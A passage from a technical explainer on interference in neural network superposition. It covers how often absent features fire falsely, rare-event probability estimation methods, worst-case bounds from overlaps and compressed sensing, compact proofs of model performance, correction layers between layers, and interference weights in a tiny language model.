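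Squaring has the opposite effect when one feature is very strong. With 24 features at value 1 and one at value 10, the squares add up to 124, and about 2,000 absent features fire. Language models seem to be closer to this case. Vompa trained SAEs on the language model Qwen3-4B and on CLIP's image encoder, and found a few extremely large activations in the language model and a flatter distribution in the image encoder. Large activations do more harm when they appear on only some inputs, because a fixed bias can cancel the contribution of one that is present on every input.

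Many language models rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before each layer reads it. Vompa notes that this scales signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The interference on an absent feature then has the same standard deviation on every input, but true readouts get weaker as more features are active. If the vector in the example always has length 64, that standard deviation is 1, and a feature that would otherwise have value 1 reads 12.8 when 25 such features are active and 6.4 when 100 are. A fixed threshold of 6.4 lets through one false activation per 13,000 inputs in both cases, but when 100 features are active it misses about half of them. The steep rise in false activations applies to readouts taken before such rescaling, or to readouts whose thresholds are lowered to keep the weaker true signals.

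### The unknown numbers

Nobody has convincingly measured n or k in a language model, but an error in n matters less than an error in k. If the layer stored 12 million features, as many as the live latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, instead of the original million, the count at k = 50 would rise from 3 to 36 per input. Raising k to about 66 with the original million features would have the same effect. Garg and colleagues similarly find that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimensions when k is fixed.

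The value of k is harder to estimate, and SAEs do not determine it. In the most common designs, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly or through a penalty. Vompa allowed 32 active latents for Qwen3-4B, and the SAE reproduced 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations. But running the model on the reconstruction raised its prediction loss from 1.98 to about 2.08. The missing 0.1 percent therefore affected the model's predictions, and a good fit with 32 latents does not mean that only 32 features were active.

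Setting k, the number of active latents, too low also distorts the latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. When k was too low and the features were correlated, the latents mixed those features together, even if the true directions were at right angles. Small overlaps between the directions made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern. An SAE with the wrong k can therefore return latents that look like features but don't show how many features were active.

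These gaps leave the absolute estimate very uncertain. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the rate could be anywhere from one false activation in thousands of inputs to hundreds on each input, given what is known about k. Comparisons between inputs are more reliable because they depend only on the shape of the tail. Inputs with more active features, stronger ones or larger overlaps should have many times more false activations than typical inputs, unless rescaling causes missed features instead.

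### What a clean sample proves

Checking such an estimate by random sampling is impractical when false activations are very rare. If the true rate is p, the chance that N random inputs produce no false activations is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/N. Finding none in 100,000 inputs therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, but it doesn't distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Ruling out rates above one in a billion with the same confidence takes about three billion inputs with no false activations.

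Finding a few false activations in a sample is not much more useful for estimating their rate than finding none. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that about four billion samples contain only about four occurrences of an event with probability one in a billion. An estimate based on four occurrences has a standard error of 48 percent.

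Averages are especially misleading when errors come in batches. In an extreme example, Li and colleagues simulated a network that checks whether both features in each pair are present by adding their readouts and comparing the sum with 1.5. The network had 1,024 active features and 1,024⁶⁴ stored ones. None of the 4,096 simulated inputs produced an error, but the exact calculation gave an average of about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per input. Occasionally, the readout of one active feature is so high that its sums with the readouts of a huge number of absent features exceed 1.5. These cases are too rare to appear in the sample, but they contain almost all of the errors.

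Plain readouts of single features share much less, so the conditions for a low average number of false activations are the same as the conditions for most inputs to have none. Later layers that combine features are closer to the pair example.

These bounds apply only to the distribution the samples came from. Three billion inputs from ordinary web text with no false activations would be little evidence about inputs that activate an unfamiliar set of features.

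### Estimating the probability of rare events

The alternative is to calculate the probability of a rare event instead of waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up this problem for small language models and called it low probability estimation. The event they studied was a model giving a particular token the highest score as the next word. This differs from a false activation, but both are rare crossings of a boundary in activation space.

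They used transformers with one, two and four layers and a width of 512, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion inputs. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and weights each occurrence to correct for the change. The other two extrapolated from ordinary samples. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and took the area beyond zero as the estimated probability. The better one split each activation vector into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, and assumed the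 two parts were independent. Combining every first part with every remainder turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling did best, the splitting method came next, and the bell curve was barely better than always guessing one well-chosen constant. The √(k/m) estimate may be unreliable too, because it also relies on the tail of a bell curve. In the same small models, Parulekar and Liu got tuning losses about five times lower when they modeled the activations with a distribution that has heavier tails than the normal distribution. If interference in trained networks also has heavy tails, the figures in the table are too low in the rarest cases.

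Wu and Hilton considered importance sampling an incomplete solution because it has to find inputs that cause the event. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu tested the same models and found that the ranking depended partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are known only in a benchmark. This adjustment replaced the zeros with small positive numbers.

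Their own method works on activation vectors instead of text. It starts with a population of vectors that resemble the model's usual ones and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It discards the vectors that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random while keeping them above the threshold and close to the usual distribution. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. Multiplying together the fractions kept in each round gives the probability. If each round keeps half the vectors, thirty rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

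This method's estimates were usually closer to the truth than those of the splitting method, which overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. But its errors varied more from token to token, and the splitting method scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. An auditor looking for dangerous failures might prefer the splitting method because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu warn that some of the vectors their method finds may not correspond to any text, and that nobody has tried it on models as large as today's.

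Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use no samples. They describe each layer's activations by their averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. They then use the weights to calculate how each layer changes these statistics. One of their tests considers the event that a unit's value exceeds 3, which is very similar to a false activation.

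With a computing budget equal to about 5,700 samples, the method from Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. At those probabilities, sampling was less accurate than guessing zero. But the networks had random weights and received random normal inputs. The guarantees do not cover trained networks, which Wu and colleagues call a key open challenge. Because superposition is a product of training, the method cannot yet be used to estimate how often a feature in a trained network activates falsely.

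Other recent work estimates how often rare behaviour occurs in larger models, though it is less directly relevant to features. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed question are harmful, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each question in a test set is to produce a bad answer, and extrapolates from the worst questions to the much larger number a deployed model receives. The forecast assumes that later questions resemble the test set, and off-distribution inputs violate that assumption.

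Wu and Hilton suggest avoiding this dependence by estimating the failure rate under a distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model might meet in use. They had catastrophic behaviour in mind, and note that a catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident. False activations don't satisfy that condition, since most of them would be accidents. The estimated rate of false activations would depend heavily on which odd combinations of concepts the evaluator included and how much weight each received.

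## Can interference be bounded in the worst case?

Interference can be bounded in the worst case if the number and strength of active features are limited. Studies usually assume at most k active features, each with a value of at most 1. Unlike estimates for typical inputs, the bound holds for every input within these limits, however rare, but it covers far fewer active features.

### A certificate from the largest overlap

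Suppose the feature directions have length 1, activations lie between 0 and 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ. Each active feature adds at most μ to the readout of an absent one, so k active features add at most kμ. If kμ is below the threshold, no input with k active features can cause a false activation. Computing this bound requires only the overlaps between pairs of directions. Checking every set of active features would be infeasible, since there are about 6 × 10¹²⁴ ways to choose 25 features from a million.

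The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so the minimum average given earlier yields the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap μ is at least 0.0156, so even the best possible packing can guarantee no false activations at a threshold of 0.5 only when at most 32 features are active. Storing fewer features barely helps, because the lower bound on μ stays close to 1/√m as long as the number of features n is much larger than the dimension m. The guarantee therefore covers at most about √m/2 active features. If a packing reached the bound, all its overlaps would have the same size, and the overlaps of 33 active features with an inactive one, if all positive, would add up to 0.515 and cross the threshold.

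Random directions do much worse because a million directions form 500 billion pairs, and a few overlap much more than most. A lemma used by Garg and colleagues gives a 95 percent chance that no pair in this example overlaps by more than about 0.12. The worst-case guarantee then covers up to four active features.

For random directions, the certificate is only slightly too cautious. A direct estimate over all possible sets shows that, almost certainly, no five active features cause a false activation. But eight well-chosen features can make almost any absent feature fire, because the eight largest overlaps with a typical direction add up to about 0.56. When 25 active features are chosen at random, a false activation occurs on only one input in 13,000.

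### One linear readout for every input

The certificate assumes that each feature is read out along its own direction. A separate probe for each feature might do better, so the Welch bound does not determine how many active features a layer can support. Garg and colleagues answered this question for any choice of probes, requiring every readout to be within ε of the feature's true value on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

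A width of order k² log n is provably enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is provably necessary. These bounds nearly match, and both contain constants that depend on ε. The number of features that can safely be active at once, k, therefore grows only roughly like the square root of the width, even though the number stored, n, can grow exponentially.

The certificate proves that a width of order (k/ε)² log n is enough. At that width, random directions have all their overlaps below ε/k, which keeps the total interference below ε.

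Proving that a much narrower layer must fail is harder, because probes can differ from feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement where the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another and the probes are nearly parallel to one another, yet every readout is accurate. Each feature direction has an individual part and a long part that all directions share. The probes share a different long part, nearly perpendicular to the first, so the shared parts contribute almost nothing to the readouts. A large overlap between two feature directions therefore does not prove that their readouts interfere. However, this arrangement requires long vectors. If the probes and directions all have lengths close to 1 and the readouts are accurate, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction.

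The proof instead uses the n-by-n table of inner products between probes and feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because a feature that is active alone must have a readout close to 1. The table's rank is at most m, but a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and entries below δ elsewhere has rank at least of order log n/(δ² log(1/δ)). Setting δ = ε/k gives almost the required width. In a narrower layer, at least one probe must therefore pick up some other feature by more than ε/k.

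One such overlap does little harm, so the proof must show that some probe has k of them. Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each group. They then draw a graph with features as points and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in such a graph, which implies an average of at least 2k interfering features per probe. Some probe therefore has at least 2k interfering features, and at least k of those overlaps have the same sign. Switching on these k features at value 1 changes the readout by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

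If the k overlaps are positive, an absent feature gets a false reading, but negative overlaps may only hide a feature that is present. So the theorem guarantees errors when a layer is too narrow, but the errors may not be false activations.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not remove the limit. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for features that are either 0 or 1, where each probe only has to give higher readouts when its feature is present than when it is absent. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts, so it can't separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it if their plain readouts overlap. This argument covers each neuron in the next layer, which takes one inner product, adds a bias and applies an activation function.

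The k² comes from covering every set of active features at once. For one set, chosen independently of the random directions, Vompa proved that a width of order k log n is enough. To cover every set, the chance of failure for each one must be so small that the total over all sets is still small. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(n/k), which multiplies the required width by about k. With 25 of a million features active, 3,800 dimensions are enough for one set by Vompa's bound, and about 61,000 are enough for all sets.

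### Nonlinear decoders

A decoder that uses the whole activation vector can do much better than separate readouts. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements. Here the signal is the list of feature values, and the measurements are the m activations. A standard decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for it to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values.

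"Suitable" usually means that the matrix W of feature directions has the restricted isometry property. For every list f with at most 2k nonzero values, W must roughly preserve its length:

(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|².

The condition covers 2k values because two lists with k nonzero values each can differ in up to 2k places. If W never shrinks such a difference to zero, no two of these lists can collide. Vompa cites a result that if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, basis pursuit succeeds, and its error stays small when the measurements contain a little noise. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once the width is of order k log(n/k). Directions that are merely far apart may not, as the collision in the triangle shows.

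*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recovery for a million concepts (n), with 100 active at once (k). It estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model layer has 4,096. The two estimates come from k log(n/k) and (k²/log k) · log(n/k) with the unknown constants set to 1, so they show how the requirements scale, not the actual widths needed.

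Another problem with the linear figure is that the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only if n is larger than 5k³/ε², which is 20 million for k = 100 and ε = 0.5. With a million features, it applies only up to k = 36, where the same formula gives about 3,700 dimensions. Inputs with up to 100 active features include those with 36, so the theorem supports only this lower bound for k = 100, which is less than 4,096.

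If each feature is read along its own direction, 4,096 dimensions are still too few. The Welch bound implies that among any million directions of length 1, at least one has 65 overlaps whose sizes add up to more than 1. By the earlier bias test, no threshold can then read that feature correctly on every input with up to 66 active features. Whether separate probes could handle 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions depends on the unknown constants.

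The table compares widths for a million features with 100 active. The last two rows use readouts along the features' own directions and a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of recovery | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder, every input, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| Readouts with the best shared threshold, most inputs | 6,900 |
| Linear readouts, every input, constant set to 1 | 20,000 |
| Best conceivable packing, every input | 38,000 |
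| Random directions, every input | at least 630,000 |

In the last case, the layer would need almost as many dimensions as features. In any narrower layer, the 100 largest overlaps of a typical direction add up to more than 0.5. Random directions therefore keep typical interference low but are very bad at preventing the worst case.

### What carries over to a trained network

These guarantees assume known directions with suitable overlaps, a limit on feature strength, and a limit on k that holds for every input. Training enforces none of these conditions. A trained layer may have a larger μ than random directions would if it behaves like the toy models, where the largest overlaps are between features that rarely occur together.

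The conditions are also hard to check after training. The pairwise certificate is easy to compute but weak, while compressed sensing guarantees depend on every set of 2k directions. An exact test for collisions requires finding the smallest linearly dependent set of directions, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues note is usually intractable. In a language model, researchers can compute overlaps only between estimated directions, such as those of an SAE, so a small μ among the latents proves nothing about features the SAE missed.

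The limit on strength matters because the certificate bounds the total value of the active features. In the best conceivable packing of the example, that total can be 32. One feature at value 10 counts as much toward it as ten features at value 1, and language models have a few extremely large activations. Training also doesn't limit k on unusual inputs, such as a text that jumps between dozens of unrelated topics. Vompa calls the connection between these guarantees and the workings of language models speculative.

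A full proof is possible when the conditions are fixed in advance. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to find which entries of a sparse vector are nonzero from fewer measurements than the vector has entries. They fixed the number of nonzero entries and required each one to lie between a chosen minimum and 1. During training they searched for the vectors on which the network did worst and trained on those. An automated verifier then bounded every output over all allowed vectors, splitting them into smaller cases where needed, until the bounds proved that every output had the right sign.

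This worked for vectors of up to 50 entries, in one case with 30 measurements. Those networks therefore never classify an absent entry as present on any allowed vector, including vectors not sampled in training. The proof does not cover a vector with one extra nonzero entry or a largest value of 1.2. The scale is also far smaller than a language model's, and the problem has a precisely defined correct answer, which most features of text lack.

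In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory in which a limit on k does hold off-distribution. They assume that there is one fixed set of features, that every possible text activates at most K of them, and that the text's representation is exactly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its value. They also assume the half of the restricted isometry property that prevents W from shrinking differences too much, so no two sets of feature values with at most K active features can produce the same representation.

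If texts also include every combination of K features, with sufficiently varied values, then the features can be proven essentially unique. Any smaller set that describes every text exactly must use at least 2K features on some text. It would then be reasonable to speak of the network's true features, although linear readouts of them could still be wrong. A layer too narrow for accurate linear readouts may allow an accurate nonlinear decoder.

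Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while the main axes of variation in the same data rarely matched. This is some evidence that the models have stable features, which critics of SAEs had doubted.

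The SAE results are weak evidence about rare inputs. The theory predicts that an SAE recovers the most common features in its training data, and the tests measure how well it recovers them. The researchers also fixed the number of active latents at 32 to 128, so the results can't show that the models never use more. The claim that every input activates at most K features is still an assumption.

### Proofs about whole models

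Researchers can also try to prove a bound on the performance of a whole trained network, without assuming anything about its features. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head and 32 dimensions for 64 possible numbers, and the models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its accuracy exactly. But Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that rely on an explanation of how the model works.

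The explanation is that the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Proofs that used part of this explanation needed about four million times less computation than checking every input and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The shortest proofs used all of it and needed up to about 67 million times less computation, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70 percent, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

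The guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because a proof must assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Some of that loss is avoidable. If two parts of the model depend on the same input number, a proof that bounds each part separately can assume a different value of that number for each. Gross and colleagues found a way to account for part of this shared dependence, which raised one guarantee from 35 to 70 percent.

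Gross and colleagues had no such remedy for small errors without any visible structure. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. The main component of this product depends only on the size of the number and is about 600 times larger than the next, so approximating the product by that component causes little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They could show that the errors do not combine so badly only by multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

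Interference creates the same difficulty. Many small overlaps usually cancel, but there may be no short explanation for why, and without one a proof has to add up their sizes as if none canceled. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't accumulate across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with arguments about typical cases, but this would give up the guarantee about rare inputs that makes a proof attractive here.

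Later work has applied the method to other small tasks. Yip and colleagues (2024) used it on modular addition, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used it on networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. The second study found that a more detailed explanation gave a better bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, since a more accurate explanation should lead to a better bound. For all of these proofs, a person had to write a new argument for each model and task.

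*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that step with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared list of latents. In the proof, each layer multiplies the reconstruction error so far by at most the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two vectors, then adds an error of its own. If that factor were 2 at every layer, eight layers could multiply the first layer's error by up to 256.

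Part of each layer's own error comes from several latents acting on the same neuron. For each input, the proof keeps only the latent with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the combined effect of the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest latent accounted for only 30 percent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The bounds were useful within a single layer of neurons but trivial for the whole model.

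Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the largest latent's share to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to about 80 percent while increasing reconstruction error by 20 percent. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest latent at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent without the penalty. The penalty makes the crosscoder's description of a layer easier to bound, but it doesn't change the network or remove interference from it. The error term also includes latents that a neuron is meant to combine, such as "negation" and "good", so it can be large even without interference.

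## Do later layers correct interference or act on it?

A false activation changes a network's output only if later layers use it. If a "dog" feature fires weakly on a text without a dog, the next layer might round the activation down to zero, or it might treat it as a real sign of a dog. Researchers have designed networks that clear such errors between layers, but the networks can do this only when few enough features are active. In a small trained language model, researchers have found connections between unrelated concepts that pass errors to the output, although these errors have little effect on ordinary text.

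Some false activations have no effect because no later layer uses them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a probe on a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights can detect whether both features in any given pair of input features are present. A probe can therefore find a feature, or a false activation of one, that the network does not use.

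### Computing new features

The bounds so far apply to reading features that a layer stores. Layers also compute new features, such as "French text about a dog" from "French" and "dog". If each input is 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute the new feature as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, computing this AND for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

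In Hänni and colleagues' construction, pairs of features share neurons instead. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. A readout tests whether features A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons that connect to both.

This sharing creates interference even if the inputs have none. Suppose each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.05, and that A and C are on but B is off. About 5 percent of the neurons that connect to A and B also connect to C, and these output 1, so the readout for "A and B" is 0.05 instead of 0. Each further active feature adds 0.05 on average, so with A and ten features other than B on, the false readout reaches 0.5. With eleven features on, none of them A or B, it is 0.12. A false AND is therefore most likely on inputs that contain one of the two concepts.

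A layer can also store far more features than it can compute. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a layer with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind, though the number it can store grows exponentially with m. They prove this by counting possible tasks. N ANDs can be listed in N! orders, and the layer's weights must specify which order the task requires, which takes about N log N bits. A layer has only m² weights, so with 4,096 neurons the limit is roughly 900,000 ANDs at one bit per weight and about 12 million at 16 bits. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit.

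*Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes from this gap that networks probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. It may also narrow down n, the unknown number of features. Hänni and colleagues suggest that a layer can both store and compute with around as many features as the square of its width, up to logarithmic factors, or about 17 million for 4,096 dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that this is an informal estimate, not a theorem.

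Shi and colleagues also explain why the limit doesn't contradict the shared-neuron construction, which in theory computes all pairs with far fewer neurons. The limit applies to a design that must handle any list of ANDs, whereas computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't need to encode which ANDs to compute. The construction also saves neurons only at enormous sizes, because its width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, and that power is about 25 billion for a million features.

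### An error budget for each layer

If one layer's slightly wrong readouts feed the next layer's AND computations, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. A bias on each feature's readout would remove small errors, as it does in the toy model, but that would need one neuron per feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features.

Hänni and colleagues solve this by placing a correction layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

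1. It reads every feature along its own direction, errors included.
2. It writes each feature's value to a small random set of neurons, with a random sign on each.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

A feature's new readout is the average over its neurons, with the signs undone. The first two steps are linear, so a single matrix performs both. The rounding step is a staircase function built from ReLUs, flat near each whole number and steep in between. If a neuron's total should be 0, the correction layer removes any error below 1/3. An error of 0.4 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.6 becomes 0.8, and anything between 2/3 and 4/3 becomes exactly 1, the value a real feature would have produced. It therefore shrinks errors below one half and enlarges many of those above it.

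A neuron's error is the sum of the reading errors of all the features written to it. These errors have random signs, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of features. The reading errors grow like √(k/m), so inputs with many active features use up more of the error the neuron can tolerate.

In the running example, with a million features, 4,096 dimensions and 25 active features, the error far exceeds the tolerance. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the construction writes each feature to about 13 neurons, so each neuron receives about 3,100 features. Each feature has a typical reading error of 0.078, and the total error on a neuron is about 4.4, or 13 times the tolerance. Writing each feature to just one neuron would still leave 244 features per neuron and an error of 1.2. Correction in this form needs a much wider layer. Hänni and colleagues state that the width must grow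 roughly like n^(2/3)k², so doubling the number of active features requires four times the width.

Adler and Shavit remove the errors completely. In their network, every neuron that should be 1 ends up at 3/4 or more after each layer, and every neuron that should be 0 ends up at 1/4 or less. Thresholding then restores exact zeros and ones, so errors don't accumulate however many layers follow. But the main construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k·2^k·log n. The factor k·2^k is 8 for two active inputs, 10,240 for ten and about 840 million for 25. Language models probably have dozens of features active at once, so this kind of exact correction seems infeasible for them.

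### What happens over budget

In Adler and Shavit's network, some inputs feed a very large number of the ANDs, as a feature like "this text is in English" might in a language model. In the unusual case that two such inputs are on together, a fixed fraction of the neurons in one part of the network fire. Without a correction, many outputs that should be 0 would come out as 1. Adler and Shavit therefore add a neuron that detects this combination and subtracts a large number from every output in that part, while another part of the network computes the AND of the two inputs.

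The extra neuron works only if at most two inputs are on, as the design assumes. If a third input is also on, some outputs in the affected part should be 1, but the neuron silences them too, causing missed activations. Adler and Shavit fix this by running many copies of the network, each of which receives a random part of the input. These copies account for the factor of 2^k.

These designs treat rare and common combinations of features alike. Hänni and colleagues choose the weights at random, and their guarantee holds with high probability for any input within the limit on k, including one an adversary picks without knowing the weights. A trained network has no such guarantee, since training may give rare combinations the largest overlaps, as it does in the toy models.

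Errors can also reach active circuits indirectly, through idle ones. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) studies how one network can hold many small circuits, most of which are idle on any given input. It redoes the error calculations of an earlier framework, in which errors grew too quickly over several layers. In its construction, most of the error comes from active circuits leaking into idle ones, which then feed noise back into the active ones at the next layer. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, and an experiment on a single layer would miss them. Linsefors expects the same of basically any network that computes in superposition over several layers.

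A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, gives each circuit an indicator for whether it should be running and spreads that indicator over six pairs of neurons, so that noise on any one pair matters less. The error calculation assumes that no two circuits share more than one neuron, which would no longer hold if the indicator were spread further. *Block structured computation in superposition* instead aims for zero error, because its author is sceptical of any scheme that leaves noise between layers. One version fitted 16,384 circuits of width 8 into a network of width 1,280. The author tested only one layer, but argues that this is enough because the output has the same format as the input.

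### Evidence of correction in trained networks

All these networks were designed by hand, and training might not find anything like them. But it does sometimes find a form of correction. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its features, using fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues describe a pattern in this network in which one feature pushes up an unrelated output through one neuron, and a second neuron pushes that output back down on the same inputs. The final ReLU sets any negative remainder to zero.

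Whether neurons learn to share computation seems to depend on details of the training, such as the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, an early experiment appeared to show a network with 50 neurons computing 100 simple functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that its advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs and vanished when they removed the mixing. With a squared-error loss, the network computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, and the network then spread all 100 functions over shared neurons, using five to seven neurons for each function. Its outputs were about a fifth too small, and it had no correction step. This result does not show which solution a language model's loss favours.

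The evidence from an actual language model comes from GPT-2 small, where Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found plateaus around activation vectors, meaning that small changes to a vector hardly affect the output. Rounding would produce such plateaus, and Hänni and colleagues count them as weak evidence for correction. The evidence is weak because a network could ignore small disturbances for other reasons. The plateaus also don't show what happens when a rare input causes enough interference to push the activation vector off its plateau.

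### Virtual weights

A network's weights can reveal interference that its activations on common inputs don't. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The dot product of the direction a feature writes to this vector and the direction a later unit reads from it gives a virtual weight, which the network uses implicitly but doesn't store. This weight is the amount by which the feature directly changes the later unit's input when the feature's activation increases by one.

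Virtual weights are also in superposition. In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, the table of each token's direct effect on the score of each possible next token has 16.8 million entries. The model computes this table from two matrices with only 2.1 million numbers in total, and the table's rank is at most 256, so training can't set the entries independently. Raising one useful entry also shifts others, including entries between unrelated tokens. Researchers call this weight superposition and the unwanted entries interference weights.

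An interference weight is the overlap between features, calculated without running the network on any input. In the toy model, the table of virtual weights is WᵀW, the same table of overlaps that determined the false activations in the pentagon.

Olah and colleagues used this to reinterpret the toy model as a network that copies 100 numbers through 20 dimensions, with each number nonzero 2 percent of the time. Copying requires 100 weights, one from each input to its own output. The bottleneck produces a table of 10,000 weights, so the other 9,900 are interference. They trained the network twice from different random starting points. The copying weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one network did not predict the same weight in the other. With longer training, the copying weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights gained more structure but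 still did not match between the networks.

In this example, a size cutoff would separate useful weights from interference reasonably well. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder example, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the outputs are combinations of the inputs. There, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they appear to in a real one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier.

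If a weight's size isn't a reliable guide to whether it is interference, the term needs a definition. Olah and colleagues consider two main ones. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that a network without the bottleneck would have, so a weight can be partly useful and partly interference. The second counts a whole weight as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss.

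Both tests are impractical for large models because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so tens of millions of features have at least 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore compared signs of a weight's usefulness that take less computation to measure, such as how often it acts and its average effect size. A weight that acts only on rare inputs scores close to zero on both.

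### Interference weights in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss test to a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and computer code. The model has 1,024 neurons, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its polysemantic neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, with 4,096 latents. They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, latents and next-token scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the model's output exactly.

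They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of a possible next token, it is

½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the weight's source, p is the probability that the model gives to the target token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of the training corpus. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Both are measured in nats per token, the unit of the model's loss, which was 3.38 on held-out text.

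The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict the token "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, the prediction gets worse. But its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model keep the probability of "utions" very low.

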